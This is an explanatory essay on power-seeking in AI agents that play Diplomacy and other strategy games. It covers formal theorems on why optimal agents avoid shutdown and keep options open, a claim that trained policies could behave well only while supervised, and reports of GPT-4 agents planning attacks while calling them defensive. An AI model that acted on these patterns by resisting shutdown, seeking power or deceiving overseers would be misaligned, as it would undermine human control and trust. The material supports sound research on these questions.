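# What AI agents in strategy and diplomacy games show about where power-seeking comes from

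## Power-seeking in games and how its source could be found

In AI research, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over resources, options or other agents beyond what the current step of a task needs. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective. When one plays the board game Diplomacy or the video game StarCraft, it often takes territory, weakens its neighbours and, if the game includes talking, lies to them. Strategy games are convenient for studying power-seeking because the software records every move, so researchers can count these actions afterwards and run the game again with one condition changed.

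The record doesn't show why the agent expands. It may expand because expansion earns points, or because the map and the other players make staying still a losing strategy. It may also have learned the habit from people, who have played these games to win for decades and written about conquest for much longer. The cause affects what we should expect from similar agents outside games. A different objective should remove the behaviour if the scoring rule is responsible, but a habit learned from human text could persist.

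### The games

Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, puts seven players in charge of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 provinces on the map are supply centres, each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves twelve unclaimed. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. But a unit can give up its own move to add its strength to another unit's. This is called support, and Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) treats it as the most critical part of the rules. A unit can support another player's unit, so players have reason to negotiate. They do this before each turn, privately if they like, then write their orders in secret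 and reveal them all at once. Their promises are not binding. If the surviving players agree to a draw, they share it equally. Researchers use both this full game, called press Diplomacy, and a version without messages, called no-press Diplomacy.

StarCraft II runs in real time, usually with two players who build and fight at the same time. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues explain in *StarCraft II* (2017) that to win, a player must gather minerals and gas, put up production buildings, build an army and destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players generally see only the parts of the map where they have units, and must send scouts to see the rest. They may not learn whether a choice made in the opening minutes was good until the armies meet, thousands of steps later. Two players competing for one win have little to negotiate, though a player can still mislead an opponent who sees only part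 of the map.

The label 4X comes from a 1993 magazine preview of the space game Master of Orion, in which Alan Emrich listed "explore, expand, exploit and exterminate" as the essentials of the genre. The best-known example is Sid Meier's Civilization, from 1991. The player starts small, scouts the map, founds cities, works the land around them, researches technology, and deals with rivals by trade, treaty or war. A player can win by conquest or, depending on the game, by launching a spacecraft to another planet, winning an election among the rival powers, accumulating culture, or having the highest score when the turns run out. Players who pursue these other victories can still end up at war, because once all the land is owned, anyone who wants more must take it from someone else.

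### What to count in a game log

Expansion is taking more territory, bases, units or income within a game, and is easy to measure by comparing a player's holdings at two dates. Dominance is reducing what other players can do, by conquest, exclusion, threat or elimination. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If France moves into Belgium, which nobody owns at the start, France has expanded and no rival has lost anything it held. If France takes Munich, France has expanded and Germany also has one fewer centre to support its forces. If a French army only blocks a German move, that counts as dominance even though France's holdings don't grow. In a game log, the signs of dominance are centres captured from an owner, units dislodged or blocked, players eliminated and, in press games, threats in the messages.

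Deception means causing another player to hold a false belief to one's own advantage, and a log of messages and orders may not be enough to identify it. Renegade Game Studios gives an example in its explanation of blocked moves. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to stay. Germany has ordered an army into Prussia and a fleet into the space that army was leaving, and neither can move. The log shows a broken promise, meaning a stated commitment that later moves did not honour. But it would look identical if Russia had changed its mind after the conversation or written the wrong order by mistake. A broken promise counts as deception only if it was insincere when made, so the researcher also needs evidence of what the player intended when sending the message. Some software agents store a plan at that moment, which helps. Without such evidence, a tally of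 broken promises will include honest changes of plan. The tally will always miss deception by carefully chosen true statements.

A high count on any of these measures does not show an unusual appetite for power, because the rules may leave no other way to win. In Diplomacy, a player needs 18 centres to win outright, but taking all twelve unclaimed centres would bring a player's total to only 15, or 16 as Russia. The winner must therefore take at least two centres from other players. No rule forces an attack on any particular turn, since a unit without orders holds its place, and players can always agree to a draw. StarCraft is stricter, because a player wins by destroying everything the opponent has built, while in Civilization conquest may be optional throughout the game. Because of these differences, the same number of attacks means something different in each game.

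So one has to separate behaviour the rules require for victory, behaviour that is merely useful for winning, and behaviour that is neither. Capturing supply centres is both required and useful, because nobody wins outright without it and each capture brings another unit. Lying to an ally is never required but may be useful. An attack that loses the agent points is neither. Suppose a Diplomacy agent earns a share of any draw, and it betrays an ally even though the betrayal lowers its expected score. The points on offer do not explain that move, which makes it the most informative kind of evidence about where power-seeking comes from. It is also the easiest to misread, since weak players blunder. One check is whether the agent wrongly attacks more often than it wrongly sits still, because an agent that makes both mistakes equally often is just playing badly.

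### How an agent comes by its behaviour

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions in each situation. Developers can produce one in several ways, and each introduces a different influence on the policy.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its policy so that the reward tends to rise. In self-play, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it can train without any human games. Imitation learning trains the agent to predict and reproduce the moves or messages of human players, good or bad. Human-regularised training combines reinforcement learning with imitation, so the agent pursues a reward but is penalised for straying from a model of human play.

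General-purpose language models are trained differently. They first learn to predict text, much of it written by people, and post-training then shapes how they behave as assistants or agents. A researcher who wants such a model to play Diplomacy can skip training on the game and describe the rules and the goal in words. That goal is a stated objective rather than a reward. The difference matters for experiments because rewriting the sentence "win the game" changes what the model reads but not the tendencies it acquired in earlier training.

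An agent trained by reward to play StarCraft can be given different rewards. Vinyals and colleagues offered two. The first, given at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The second is the game's own running score, which adds up a player's current resources, upgrades, units and buildings. It rises as the player mines and falls as the player loses units, and it is not zero-sum, because both sides can gain points at the same time. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent rewarded with that score may pass up the attack that would have won the game.

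### Three candidate sources

The first possible source of power-seeking is the reward an agent trained on or the objective it was given. An experimenter can test this by changing only what earns points and keeping the map, the opponents and the human data the same. For example, the experimenter could reward a Diplomacy agent for surviving to a draw instead of for reaching 18 centres. If the reward or objective drives the behaviour, expansion and betrayal should fall when they no longer help the agent score, and return when they help again. An agent that learned from reward has to be retrained under the new reward, because a finished policy will keep doing what it learned under the old one.

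Environment dynamics are all the conditions that determine which actions work, including how scarce resources are, how easily a player can defend them, whether promises are binding, whether the same players will meet again, and how others respond to an attack. If these conditions are the source of power-seeking, agents with the same payoff and training data should become peaceful or warlike as the conditions change. For example, an agent rewarded only for its own income has little to gain from war on a map with plenty of empty land, but the same reward may favour invasion if other players own all the land.

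The remaining candidate is human data. Researchers can test it by comparing agents that share a reward and a map but learned from different sources, for example one that began by imitating human games and one that began from random moves in self-play. If human play is responsible, the imitator should attack in positions where the other does not, and its aggression should vary with the games it imitated, so that training on cautious players' games produces a cautious agent. Retraining a language model without human text is expensive, but a researcher can instead keep the rules and payoffs and change the story around them, presenting the same contest as a war in one version and as an abstract puzzle in another. If the model is reproducing what people write about war, its moves should differ between the two versions.

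In practice, these comparisons are hard to make cleanly because the three sources overlap. The payoff sets the agent's goal and the environment determines which actions serve it, so "the agent expands because expansion raises its payoff" and "the agent expands because the map rewards expansion" can describe the same fact. Self-play makes the two harder to separate. The opponents are copies of the agent, so a new reward changes them too, and with them a large part of the environment. An experimenter who wants to change only the payoff must keep a fixed set of opponents. Human records reflect both payoff and environment, because the people in them were trying to win under those rules and on that map. An agent that imitates them can therefore play like people who were rewarded for conquest, even if it never received such a reward itself.

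Watching a single agent cannot show why it seeks power. An agent playing France might take Munich because its reward came from reaching 18 centres, because Germany had left the city open and would have attacked France a turn later, or because it learned from human players of France, who often do the same. All three explanations predict the same move, and observing a thousand more games by the same agent would only give a more exact description of its policy. Researchers can distinguish the explanations by changing one factor, such as the reward, and checking whether the agent plays differently. Preferably, they would vary two factors in every combination, since the effect of a reward may depend on the map.

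### What the disputants hold

The claim that power-seeking needs no special cause goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted." His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) starts from a chess robot that picks whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so by its own values being switched off is very bad, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in concern for anyone hurt in the process. Omohundro also argued that rivals profit from any inconsistency in an agent's choices, which pushes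 the agent to behave like a rational economic actor.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects the chess robot argument. Unlike the robot, an ordinary chess program can only choose among legal chess moves, none of which affects a power switch. Most agents that play Diplomacy or StarCraft are likewise limited to actions inside the game. Experiments with such agents can show whether an agent seeks resources useful for many ends within a set of rules, but not whether it would try to act outside those rules.

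Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but no drive to do it.

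Bostrom also limited his most sweeping conclusions to a superintelligence without serious rivals. Agents competing with others of similar power may find that expanding is not worthwhile, and he granted that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways not yet fully understood. This qualification applies to Diplomacy, where seven powers start nearly equal. If instrumental convergence holds there, a power's expansion should depend on what its neighbours can do in response.

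Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, took the opposing side in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in the history of violent primates. In their view, intelligence is a useful adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and does not by itself make an animal want to rule others. They added that the survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. As evidence, they cited Asian elephants, another intelligent species, whose females live in close cooperation without clear dominance hierarchies while the males fight over mates. This suggested to them that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intellect. A newer essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, bases the argument on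 training instead of evolution. It says that developers optimise a model's parameters for performance on tasks, and that this objective does not include the system's own persistence.

Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it. They disagree about whether a harmless goal is enough to produce power-seeking as a by-product. Games are an awkward case for LeCun and Zador's evolutionary argument, because in Diplomacy the task itself is to survive and hold more supply centres, and self-play keeps whatever policy does this best. They could accept that an agent dominates in a game and still deny that it would do so elsewhere. Their clearest prediction is therefore about what agents do when dominance is no longer rewarded.

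It also assumes that AI systems start without the motives that evolution gave humans, which is doubtful for systems that learn from people. Bostrom allowed that an AI could inherit human motives, though he had in mind a digital copy of a human brain. Training on text may be an easier route. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a general account of this kind in 2026. According to its *Persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be the default in AI assistants, without developers having to instil it. The longer version compares a language model to an author who can simulate a vast range of characters learned from data, including the assistant. On this account, a model trained on memoirs, military histories and accounts of Diplomacy games has learned from many examples of people who wanted power, and a prompt that makes it the ruler of France in 1901 may lead it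 to simulate one of them. It could then seek power without having a survival instinct or calculating that conquest is useful.

The best-known reply to LeCun and Zador does not depend on anything AI might inherit from humans. In the online argument that followed their article, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It has "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions", as reprinted by Parlons Futur, yet Russell regarded it as a simple mathematical observation that such a robot has reason to keep itself running. LeCun was not persuaded. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thought that both sides had made good points but missed the question. In his view, they should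 have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about which objectives the agent might have, and then asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it. Those probabilities can differ because training may never find the optimal policy, and imitation may teach an agent to conquer where conquest does it no good. Some questions about what is optimal can be answered mathematically, but finding out what agents learn requires experiments.

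## Why most goals make more options useful

Turner's question of how probable it is that seeking power is optimal has a mathematical answer in simple environments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) derived it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states the agent can be in, actions it can take in each state, and a rule giving the chance of every next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as the environment allows. Turner and colleagues studied what optimal policies tend to have in common across many reward functions.

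### Measuring options

A person with money can pursue almost any plan, and a person tied to a chair can pursue hardly any. Turner and colleagues took this everyday sense of power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and made it a quantity that they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. V(s, γ) is the optimal value, the largest discounted total that any policy can collect under R starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from D, a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining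 total into an average per step, since the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one end state, where the agent stays permanently, and the right corridor leads to a choice of three end states. The corridors give no reward. Each end state gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

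An agent in the left corridor must accept the one outcome at its end, which is worth 1/2 on average. An agent in the right corridor can pick the best of three. The chance that all three draws fall below x is x³, so the largest has density 3x². Its average is the integral of 3x³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. The left corridor therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and the right corridor 3/4, whatever the value of γ.

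The right corridor is also the better choice three times in four, because four independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to be the largest and three of them lie on the right. This second figure doesn't depend on the draws being uniform. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the largest is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting rearrangements like these, so their theorems apply to any starting set of rewards.

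The calculation uses only the shape of the map and the fact that the agent picks the best outcome it can reach, without assuming instincts or ambition. This is Turner and colleagues' response to the view that fears of power-seeking come from imagining AI systems as human. They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player who walks into a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, including ones that look nothing like Pac-Man's score. Similarly, if shutdown puts the agent in a single state it cannot leave, an optimal agent that cares enough about the long run will avoid shutdown under most reward functions.

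These results concern shares of reward functions, so individual reward functions can be exceptions. If the 10 is on the left, the optimal agent goes left, even though it gives up three options. The choice with more POWER is also not always optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. Three resting places in a row, A, B and C, reproduce these numbers. An agent that enters at A can stop there or move on to B and C, while one that enters at B can reach only B and C. Entering at A keeps more options open, but it wastes a move unless A is the best place to stop.

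### From optimal agents to trained ones

Agents trained on complicated games are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that makes it choose from A can be rearranged into one that makes it choose from B. If n rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as lead to A.

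In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can go left into a ghost or right to a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, so it heads for the ghost. If we swap the values of death and the cherry, it goes for the cherry, and if we swap death and the apple, it goes for the apple. For each setting that kills the agent, these swaps produce two that keep it alive. The agent doesn't have to maximise anything for this to work. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is also retargetable. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that walks into the ghost whatever its setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

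How retargetable a training method is depends partly on how good it is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the game's first room, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword in one of them, as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents with a stronger tendency to keep their options open.

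However, the answer can depend on whether we assign values to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five actions and will die unless it first climbs down the ladder. If we assign values to the actions themselves, the player will, under most settings, prefer one of the other four and die. It will usually climb down if we assign values to final outcomes, because far more outcomes lie in that direction. The theorem is relevant to power-seeking only if the agent's choices depend on where it ends up.

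In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked how much of the result still holds once training has shaped the agent's goal. They start with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set because the same moves achieved both. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

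Suppose the agent reaches a state it never visited in training and can choose whether to shut down. Changing the rewards of unvisited states does not affect its behaviour in training, so the altered goals remain in the set. For any goal that leads the agent to shut down, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could return to repeatedly. In this model the agent receives the shutdown reward once but the other state's reward on every visit, so a sufficiently patient agent now prefers to keep running. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n altered versions that lead the agent to keep running. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, that is three quarters, as at the fork.

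Krakovna and Kramar state the assumptions behind their proof. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked that goal at random from the compatible set. The environment must be finite, the rewards nonnegative and the discount factor high. The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any state it saw in training. This last condition does not fit a Diplomacy agent that keeps playing Diplomacy very well, since every game starts from the same position under the same rules. It is more plausible for an agent moved from a game to a different kind of work.

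### When someone else has options too

Now suppose a rival joins the agent at the fork in a zero-sum game. The rival knows what each end state is worth and can close one of the three on the right before the agent chooses. It will close the best one, leaving the agent with the second best of three uniform draws. That averages 1/2, which is no better than the left corridor. An agent already in the right corridor would therefore give up as much as 1/4 in expected reward to stop the rival from closing anything. In a game like this, an agent has a reason to take away a rival's options in order to protect its own.

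Turner and colleagues said that they did not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner (2021) began to address this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, using games in which every player has a private goal and all players move once, at the same time. They define a player's POWER as the reward it could get from its best reply to the other players' fixed strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making the best reply to the others.

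Chess shows why the players' POWER can add up to more than their rewards do. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the rewards add up to 0. When two beginners play, either could win by playing perfectly against the other's weak moves, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. As they improve, each has fewer mistakes to exploit, and the sum falls towards 0. Stavrianos inferred that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. A commenter objected that this was obvious, since better play in such a game always leaves opponents less room. Turner replied that he had at first wrongly expected the sum to stay constant however well people played.

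The proof covers a single round of simultaneous choices, so it doesn't directly describe a campaign lasting years of game time. In Diplomacy, two players can also gain together at the expense of a third, even if the total payoff is fixed. A German army in Munich threatens France when the two are at war, but can support a French attack when they are allies. The argument for destroying another player's options therefore applies fully to a two-player StarCraft match in which only winning counts, but whether it applies in Diplomacy depends on who the other player is and what they intend.

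One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a group ordering pizza who all want the same toppings, but would each give in to anyone who suggested something else. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

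Agents can conflict even when their goals aren't opposed, as a simulation on a three-by-three grid illustrates. An agent representing a human first learned its policies while an agent representing an AI moved at random. The AI agent then learned its own policies against the human agent's fixed ones. When the two had identical rewards, their POWER matched in all 81 joint positions. When their rewards were independent, their POWER had a correlation of about −0.5. The human agent was worse off where the AI agent had more room to move, even though neither could block the other. The conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

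Some of this conflict comes from the experiment's design. Rewards depended on both agents' positions, so each agent had a stake in where the other stood, and the human agent never got a chance to adapt. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect conflict between agents that have nothing against each other.

### Objections to the theorems

One worry is that power is useful by definition. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) points out that if power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful, and the claim is no longer interesting. POWER avoids this problem, at least in part, because in the example of the three resting places, most goals favour the option with less POWER. A definition that guaranteed the conclusion would not allow such a case.

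Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea that most goals make more options useful, without relying on a particular model of reinforcement learning. In his framework, an agent's power consists of the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But real options are seldom this easy to compare, because almost any action rules something out.

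Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others prefers the first position, because it is sure to be content there and has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second position, because it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about what agents tend to want.

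This matters less when an agent has a real chance of near-total control, because the ability to bring about nearly anything is attractive under almost any goal. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out some good things, such as a quiet private life. The opening of a Diplomacy game looks like such a world. A power with 16 centres and a divided opposition is much closer to having a real chance of near-total control, so the theory gives more reason to expect a grab for power late in a game than early.

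In his main argument, Gallow assumes that an agent's goals are random. He finds that a rational agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources or power. These biases can also conflict. Attacking a neighbour may open up new moves for later years while making the outcome of the war much harder to predict, and we can't tell which consideration will prevail just from knowing that the agent's goals are random.

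David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines the results of Turner and his co-authors, those of Krakovna and Kramar, and an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. As Tarsney summarises the critique, these theorems don't show what people take them to show, and they don't strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that they are narrow. They assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time, and they assume a good deal about its surroundings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, divide the world into regions among which the agent allocates resources that generate further resources. This describes a Civilization map fairly well, but it is a weaker basis for conclusions about agents in general.

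An agent also won't necessarily do what would help it achieve a goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis moves from what would help an agent to what it will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this kind of argument skips a step, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Robbing a bank would help most people pay off their mortgage, for example, but it would jeopardize their other goals. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we also need an account of what promoting a goal is before we can say that power promotes a wide range of goals. Raising the probability of achieving the goal is only one candidate.

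Tarsney partly answers the objection that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the two possibilities balance and agents remain somewhat more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This argument no longer holds when developers have trained a system to respect limits, or to imitate people who broke them, because they then know something about which way its preferences lean.

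### Does training draw goals at random?

The theorems count possible goals and give each rearrangement of a goal equal weight. Turner and colleagues admitted that some goals are likelier than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward function, but added that one without bad side effects may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar exclude goals that conflict with the agent's behaviour in training, but they still treat the remaining goals as equally likely.

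Real training could make power-seeking goals more or less likely than an even draw would. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), it would favour them. A policy with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high reward for this, and training would then strengthen the goals that made it behave well. But developers can also penalise attempts to gain control, which should reduce power-seeking if the penalties change the agent's goals and don't merely teach it to be careful when watched.

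Turner himself now doubts the step from rewards to goals. According to a note now at the top of the post by Stavrianos, treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. On this view, reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The result may be an agent that pursues reward, or a collection of habits that happened to earn it. In the second case, counting reward functions is the wrong way to work out how common power-seeking would be.

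In a game, the designers usually write down a single reward function, so there is no range of goals to average over. Options are still useful because a player with one fixed aim doesn't know what its opponents will do next, and a position with many good replies protects it against surprises. Chess players like mobile pieces for this reason, although checkmate is the aim of every game. An extra supply centre in Diplomacy is useful in the same way, because the extra unit it supports can attack, defend or help an ally. An agent may learn to collect centres because they were repeatedly useful in training. Whether it would keep collecting them under a scoring rule that made them worthless depends on what it learned, and the only way to find out is to change the rule.

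## How the scoring rule shapes expansion and aggression

Changing the scoring rule is easy in a small game. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play Pong, a video game in which each side tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, and varied the rewards. Agents with competing rewards learned to score efficiently, while those with collaborative rewards learned to keep the ball in play as long as possible. But Pong offers few ways to seek power. A Diplomacy player has up to six rivals, so a new scoring rule can change whom it attacks as well as how often.

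### What a draw is worth

A Diplomacy player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole prize, but players also need to know what a draw is worth. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) gives the two most common answers. Draw-size scoring keeps the equal split of the published rules, however much land each survivor holds. Under sum-of-squares scoring, player i receives

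C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

where C_i is the number of supply centres that player i controls.

Suppose three players survive with 12, 11 and 11 centres. The leader's sum-of-squares share is 144/(144 + 121 + 121), or 0.373. If the leader takes one centre from a neighbour, the counts become 13, 10 and 11, and its share rises to 169/390, or 0.433. Under draw-size scoring, the same capture adds nothing to the leader's score, because three players still survive and each still gets 1/3. The leader can raise its share to 1/2 by eliminating one of the others, but that is a far bigger task. It is also delicate, because two players who own all 34 centres between them can only draw at 17 each, since a player with 18 wins.

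A small survivor is an easier target. In the next table, a player with 12 centres faces rivals with 11, 10 and 1.

| What happens before the draw | Leader's sum-of-squares share | Leader's draw-size share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.393 | 1/4 |
| The leader takes a centre from the rival with 11 | 0.457 | 1/4 |
| The leader takes the smallest rival's only centre | 0.433 | 1/3 |
| The rival with 11 takes that centre instead | 0.371 | 1/3 |

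Sum-of-squares scoring makes the strongest rival the best target, because taking a centre from a player who holds many reduces the sum of squares more than taking one from a player who holds few. The best target under draw-size scoring is the weakest rival, and the leader gains even if another player eliminates it.

Human players have noticed both effects. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* points out that players can "improve" a draw by eliminating players who are not crucial to it. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a forum post, a player in their first sum-of-squares game complains that strong players have a huge incentive to fight over centres that help them neither draw nor win, while players with one or two centres have almost no reason to fight for survival. The smallest power in the table would get 1/366 of the prize under sum-of-squares scoring, against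 1/4 under draw-size scoring, so it would have much less to gain by surviving.

Researchers building Diplomacy agents have tended to use sum-of-squares scoring. The 2020 paper used it except in games where a human host picked the scoring system. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tuned a language model for the game, still used it as one of two main measures. A high score in this literature therefore reflects territory taken as well as games won, and an agent that settled early for an equal draw would get a mediocre score.

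The curvature of the scoring rule also affects whether a war is worth fighting. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) discuss a version of Diplomacy that ends after a fixed number of turns and scores each player by, for example, the square root of its centre count. If two neighbours have five centres each and a war is equally likely to move one centre in either direction, winning adds 0.213 to a player's score under this rule and losing subtracts 0.236, so fighting lowers the expected score. Under sum-of-squares scoring, if four other powers also hold five centres and the last holds four, the same war raises the expected score, because winning adds 0.064 and losing subtracts 0.055. Mukobi and colleagues thought that players under the square-root rule might take the unclaimed centres and then mostly stay put, and they wanted a game for their experiments in which peace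 would take more skill.

### Paying players to disarm

In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns points after every winter equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A power with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, but it would earn five points if it disbanded all its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, reaching 18 centres brings no victory, and each player tries to maximise its own total. Land is still valuable, but all seven powers can gain by disarming together. That isn't possible under either way of scoring a draw, because both are zero-sum.

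Disarming is safe only if the neighbours leave undefended centres alone. Mukobi and colleagues analysed this on a simplified map where six or more players each start beside an unclaimed centre. Every player takes the centre beside it, waits until an agreed year and then disbands all its units. If one of them breaks the plan, the others seize its centres. They proved that no player can gain by breaking the plan unless the players disarm with exactly two years left, when a cheat can occupy undefended centres before the others have time to retaliate. Everyone is better off disarming earlier, but an early date also leaves more years in which somebody could rearm, so the others must be able to organise a punishment.

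The experiments used models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. None had been trained for the task. Each model played five games. In each game, one model received the rules and the goal in a prompt and played all seven powers for ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn.

Mukobi and colleagues measured welfare by multiplying the seven powers' average yearly points and taking the seventh root. The result is zero if any power earns nothing, so one rich power cannot produce a high score alone. For an upper bound, they wrote a fixed policy that splits the map peacefully, giving five centres to every power except Italy, which gets four, and disbands every unit in the first winter. This policy scores about 4.84 points per power per year. Among the models, GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant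 1.2 lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than a policy that picked actions at random, but many of the agents only matched it or did worse. Mukobi and colleagues write in their introduction that most of their agents attained high welfare, which seems overstated.

GPT-4's games were peaceful. The powers it played took unclaimed centres, soon began to disband units and did not rearm. In one game, Austria announced that it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave way at once. When Mukobi and colleagues ran similar agents in standard Diplomacy, the players took centres from one another far more often. In those games, GPT-4 explicitly planned with one power to attack another, though it always described its own aggressive moves as defensive.

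The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the payoff, because the welfare version also removes the outright win and its prompt contained extra instructions about the variant. A language model told to accumulate "Welfare Points" may also associate the phrase with peace, whether or not it works out which moves earn them. GPT-4 didn't respond fully to the standard rules either. In the few standard games that Mukobi and colleagues examined, it fought much less than human players typically do, even though it could not win outright without taking other players' centres.

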